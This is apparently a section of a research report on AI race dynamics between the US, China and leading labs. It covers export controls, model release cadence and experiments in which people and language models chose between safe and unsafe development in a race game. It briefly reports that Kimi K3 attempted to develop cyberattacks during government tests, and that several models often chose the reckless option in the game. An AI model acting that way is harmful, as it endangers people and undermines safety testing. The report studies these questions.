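Actions that lose a country money are better evidence. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Nvidia took a charge of several billion dollars on unsold stock after the government required licences for its H20 chip. A government that imposes such losses on its own industry cares about staying ahead. But giving up billions in sales is far from accepting a disaster, and the government later loosened some of the controls.

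China's conduct is harder to interpret. According to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the same congressional commission, most Chinese laboratories publish their models' code and weights. At a conference in 2026, President Xi Jinping called for openness, cooperation and sharing in AI. A government that dreaded an American victory might not want its companies to give their best work to American developers.

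There is also a less friendly explanation for this openness. Luong argues that wide adoption of Chinese models leads to improvements and then more adoption, which helps Chinese industry. Jin and colleagues see openness partly as protection against being cut off from foreign technology. They examined how often developers copied open language-model projects to work on them, around the time of major American policy announcements. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The timing is consistent with a response to American pressure but doesn't prove one.

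On balance, the conduct of both governments fits an enmity of 0.7 or less better than an enmity of 1. Neither has acted in public as though losing the race would be as bad as a catastrophe, and experts dispute whether Beijing is racing to superintelligence at all. An enmity of 1 is therefore an upper limit, and the evidence supports only the weaker claim that the states are more hostile to each other than the companies are.

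### What companies know about one another

A company can test a rival's model as soon as it is released, and testing firms publish comparisons within days. Releases are frequent. OpenAI, for example, released five new versions of its main model between December 2025 and July 2026, four to eleven weeks apart.

A release can also reveal that an idea works. OpenAI disclosed little about how it had built o1, its first reasoning model, but the release confirmed what researchers had long suspected, that letting a model reason for longer would give it new abilities. Competitors then shifted their efforts to a target they knew they could reach.

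Rivals can't learn everything from released models. For 2026, Epoch AI's table includes estimates of the computing power used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5, but none for the main models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Rivals also can't test a model that a company is still using only internally. Researchers who change employers bring some of this information with them, as the departures from Google DeepMind suggest.

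The assumption that information is public is therefore roughly right for companies, with a delay. The length of the delay depends on how far internal models are ahead of released ones, which outsiders can only guess. The few weeks between releases are well under the 11 months that the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model could tolerate at a 3 percent annual risk, but a company could have had a model for much longer before releasing it.

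### What governments know about each other

The assumption of private information fits the race between states poorly for released models. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its launch, before its weights were due to come out. Once a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, American officials can run the model on their own computers and study it for as long as they like.

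Beijing can't do the same with the leading American models, because their developers keep the weights secret. When the British and American testers compared those models with K3, they ran the American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. A Chinese official would normally have to use the public version. Washington probably knows more about released models, but the congressional testimony about espionage suggested that Beijing may know more about what happens inside laboratories.

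For secret work, the private-information case fits much better. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may not appear in the financial and supply-chain records that governments use to track chips. States may also refuse to let inspectors into classified research programmes, so a state with no secret AI project would struggle to prove this. Recruitment is hard to hide, because few researchers can advance the frontier and others might notice if a government hired many of the best for a secret project.

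Even someone with perfect access to a model could misjudge its abilities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments with the same data could therefore disagree about who was ahead. Neither government says publicly what its intelligence services know about the other's programme, so the claim that they know little about each other's secret work rests mainly on the opinions of former officials and analysts.

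### Whether cutting corners saves time

The capability weight depends on how much time precautions take. Going by Gan's figures, using computing power for safety seems to slow a laboratory only slightly. Raising the share of its chips used for research from 50 to 95 percent shortens Gan's race only from 18 months to 15. Moving the 5 percent reserved for safety into research would save about two weeks.

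The top score on Epoch AI's index rises by about 1.2 points a month, so a company that spent an extra month on testing would fall behind by four times OpenAI's June lead over Anthropic, but by only about a seventh of OpenAI's lead over Alibaba, the best-placed Chinese developer. Shortening tests might therefore change the order among the leading companies, but it would do much less to change whether the United States or China leads.

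These gaps allow a rough estimate of the capability weight, μ. In the 2013 model, two teams differ by a third of μ on average, so the eight-point gap between the countries suggests a μ of about 24 points. With nine teams, the average gap between the strongest and weakest is four-fifths of μ, so the companies' 12-point spread suggests a μ of about 15 points. The formulas express μ as a multiple of what a team gains by dropping every precaution, so the table converts the two estimates for different values of that gain.

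| Time saved by dropping every precaution | μ for the companies | μ for the states |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Six months | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Three months | 4.4 | 6.9 |

The company race became the more dangerous one at a μ of 2.14, which is within the table's range. Based on the estimates, μ may also be higher between the states, which would make their race safer than it appeared in the main comparison. But each estimate uses only a single month's scores, and nobody outside the companies can measure how much time full precautions would take.

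Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks during the government tests, yet it was still well behind the leading American models. This shows little about what a company could gain by neglecting safety during research, because weak safeguards on a finished product probably save little development time. Much of the lag seems more likely to come from differences in access to chips.

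### Whether a lead of months decides anything

Leads have become shorter. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the top model on Epoch AI's index for roughly a year after March 2023. The longest lead since then was o1's, which lasted a little over three months.

A company can lead for longer than any one of its models, because its next model may take the lead from the last. OpenAI had the highest score for most of the period from August 2025 to June 2026, though Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead for about three weeks. Despite OpenAI's long lead, Anthropic had almost caught up by June.

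Inventing a method first has not guaranteed a lead. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in some other technologies have lasted for decades, including stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, huge investments and know-how that is hard to write down, whereas AI methods spread through papers, public access to models and staff who change jobs. The American lead in chips is the more durable kind, which may be why China still lags while individual companies keep overtaking one another.

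Rivals also expect leads to be brief. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Elon Musk predicted that China would have a model of the same class in the first quarter of 2027. Morales (2026) reports in *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk that China will have* that Jie Tang, the head of Z.ai, replied that it wouldn't take that long.

All this suggests that the competition has had low decisiveness so far. That favours the companies, because luck makes a close race much safer for mildly hostile rivals than for bitter ones.

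However, the record comes from a period when human researchers did most of the work and no company was close to an AI that could take over the next stage of development. It can't show whether an AI that improves itself would turn a short lead into a lasting one.

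## How people and AI models behave when they play the race

Every disaster probability calculated from the race models assumes that competitors play an equilibrium. If real competitors behave differently, the models may be wrong about how the two races rank and when competitors would pause. Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested how players behave in a simple AI race, one with people playing for money and the other with language models.

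### The race that people played

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing one other company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it should last nine rounds on average.

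The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race, but the loser faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Each pair played with only one of the three caps.

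Two players who always choose Safe can each expect 59 units. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect 61 units with the 10 percent cap, 27 with the 60 percent cap and 7 with the 90 percent cap. Both therefore do much better playing safe when the cap is high. But a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with a 90 percent cap, that choice brings a 10 percent risk of a setback and raises the player's expected payoff from 59 to 99 units.

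### People respond to danger less than the equilibrium does

Fernández Domingos and Han worked out the equilibria for players who choose among four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and starting with either Safe or Unsafe and then copying the rival's last move. With a cap of 10 or 60 percent, everyone in equilibrium always chooses Unsafe. With a cap of 90 percent, everyone starts with Safe and then copies the rival, so nobody ever chooses Unsafe.

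From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time with the 10 percent cap and 56 percent of the time with either of the higher caps. They were more careful than the equilibrium predicts when the danger was low, and far less careful when it was high. With the 90 percent cap, a player who chose Unsafe in 56 percent of rounds and then won had about an even chance of losing everything.

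This counts against the hope that competitors will hold back once the danger is great enough. Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference in their planned comparison of the 60 and 90 percent caps. The 10 percent group, which they added after seeing the first results, did choose Unsafe significantly more often. People therefore seem to take some account of danger, but without the sharp switch from racing to restraint that the equilibria imply.

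Participants' attitudes to risk didn't explain their choices either. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a sure payment to a coin flip between 2 and 70 units. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move. If the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, the odds that the player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high, enough to turn an even chance into 70 percent. This gives some support to the view that competitors can restrain each other, because pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model relies on this kind of retaliation. But players who copy each other also spread recklessness, and many participants chose Unsafe in the first round, before there was anything to retaliate against.

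### Whether falling behind makes people reckless

The paper's evidence is weaker than its title, which suggests that players who are behind are the dangerous ones, as in Stafford and colleagues' theory that a state slightly behind will gamble to catch up. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would turn an even chance into 57 percent. The effect is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round.

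The link between a player's position and Unsafe choices also depends on the player's own last move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe choices. In a simpler analysis that ignores these differences, position makes no clear difference. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned any of these tests in advance, and they describe the results as associations, not proof of cause.

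The finding is hard to interpret because both players could move equally fast, so one fell behind only by choosing Safe more often than the other. The laggards had therefore been the more careful players up to that point, whereas in the theory a trailing state is one that knows less about the technology.

Only winners could suffer a setback, and each Unsafe round paid 1.4 units more, so some players who were behind may have chosen Unsafe for the extra money, with no hope of catching up. The experiment can't separate this motive from a wish to catch up, and its main analysis doesn't test whether a small gap affects people differently from a large one.

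### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same two-player game to seven language models (two from OpenAI, three from Google and two from Anthropic). Most were small, inexpensive versions. Each model played against a copy of itself, and the study compared 60 records of play per model with those of the 340 people.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and 73 to 83 percent for Google's models. The next table shows how the choices of five of the models changed with the cap. The prediction comes from an evolutionary model, in which players tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

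| Share of Unsafe choices | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

None of the five followed the prediction. Google's models became more careful as the cap rose, while OpenAI's barely reacted to it. Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, behaved more like a calculating player. It chose Unsafe almost every time with the 10 percent cap and almost never with the 90 percent cap, and its overall average implies that it mostly played safe with the 60 percent cap too. That is close to the best joint policy for two players, since they do better when both play safe than when both choose Unsafe once the cap is above about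 13 percent.

At every cap, some people were almost always safe, some were almost always unsafe, and many were in between. Each model's play varied less. When Pham and colleagues sorted the human players into four types, 39 percent started cautiously and 50 percent started aggressively and then tended to copy their rival. Only 6 percent mainly played to catch up, which is another reason to doubt that trailing drove most of the unsafe play. The four types overlap a good deal, so these shares are rough. The same method classed 99 percent of GPT-5-nano's records as cautious starters.

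A model can choose Unsafe about as often as people do and still be a poor substitute for them. People responded mainly to their rival, and only Claude Sonnet 5 clearly did the same. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but its rival's last move did little to predict its own next move. The most useful predictor was the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano and the cap for two of Google's models.

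The models may not have understood the game. People had to pass a comprehension test before they could play, and 27 failed it. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not among the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those about updating the state of the race and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. When they showed this model each option's payoff for the current round, its share of Unsafe choices rose from 52 to 61 percent, although the rules had not changed.

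### Races with three to five companies

The race models differ on how much extra competitors matter, so a game with more players could be valuable. Pham and colleagues ran 180 races among three, four or five companies, using two of OpenAI's models.

| Share of Unsafe choices | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

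The percentages do not rise steadily in either row. With two companies, the same models averaged 14 and 55 percent, so GPT-5.4-nano was much more reckless with three companies than with two. That would be the study's best evidence that more competitors make a race more dangerous, but the two-company races were a separate set with different instructions, and Pham and colleagues warn against treating the difference as an effect of group size.

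The payoffs also changed with the number of companies. If everyone is safe, each company earns 1 unit a round with two companies and nothing with four, and loses 0.2 with five. An equal share of the prize falls from 50 units with two companies to 20 with five. This makes choosing Unsafe more tempting. In a nine-round race with a 90 percent cap, choosing Unsafe once while everyone else is safe raises a company's expected payoff by about 40 units with two companies and about 71 with five.

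*To regulate or not*, which describes the model that both experiments adapt, predicts that the number of teams clearly matters in a short race for a large prize. If cutting corners makes a team one and a half times as fast, safe play spreads only when the risk of a setback is above 78 percent for two teams, 92 percent for four and 94 percent for five. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one reckless team, which then wins, so adding a fourth company should have mattered most with the 90 percent cap. GPT-5-nano's share of Unsafe choices roughly doubled there, from 13 to 29 percent, but it also rose with the other two caps, and GPT-5.4-nano's share hardly changed. With only ten races for each combination of model, cap and group size, the results neither confirm nor refute the prediction.

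In the larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it led or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when it was last. For GPT-5.4-nano the figures were 84 and 87 percent. But when the instructions described GPT-5-nano's executive as fond of risk, the pattern reversed, and leaders chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time and last-place companies 50 percent. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because reckless play puts a company in front, so the leaders are the ones that were already reckless. These descriptions affected choices far more than position did. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

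### How far the results apply to real races

A setback in these games hurts only the player who took the risk. With the 90 percent cap, a player whose rival is always unsafe can do better by losing on purpose. Starting with Safe and then matching the rival leaves the player half a step behind, with about 17 units and no risk, while racing level with the rival brings an expected 7 units. In a real AI catastrophe, coming second would not protect anyone. *To regulate or not* finds that sharing the damage makes little difference in a short race, but the loser of that race has only a small income to lose. People might be more careful if their choices could ruin someone else, or less careful if caution no longer protected them, and neither experiment tests this.

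Neither study reports what happens when enmity changes. The payoffs fix it at a high level, around 0.9 in the terms of the 2013 model, because a loser ends up with roughly 5 to 18 units and a successful winner with about 110 to 120. The players were companies in name, but their payoffs were closer to those of two hostile states, though the participants were anonymous strangers with no reason to hate each other. Pham and colleagues came closest to varying enmity by writing instructions that presented the rivals as either better off with mutual restraint or able to gain only at each other's expense, but their published results cover only the descriptions of attitudes to risk.

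Information did not vary either. Every player saw the rival's last move, progress and risk, so the experiment did not test what happens when programmes are secret. The stakes were also tiny. Participants earned £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of at most £5, and 44 percent of those in the main analysis were from South Africa. A company's board or a national security council might consider a 50 percent risk of ruin more carefully than someone playing for a few pounds, though it would also have more to gain.

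When researchers cast players as states, they usually give them a different game. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models act as national leaders in simulated nuclear crises, where the danger comes from escalation rather than neglected safety work. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes exercises in which people advised the US government on how to respond to a Chinese programme to build AGI. Those who believed that being first would bring a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, as the race models would suggest. Participants also had to judge how far to believe the technical claims behind China's timeline, which the online players never had to do.

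Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports on Intelligence Rising, a board game in which people play governments and companies. Its developers find that the companies usually end up in a race, and often stress safety to governments while neglecting it internally. Governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes turn to military action, an option the race models and both experiments leave out. These exercises are closer to the real situation, but no one varied the number of competitors, enmity or information one at a time, so we can't tell which of the three made the players reckless.
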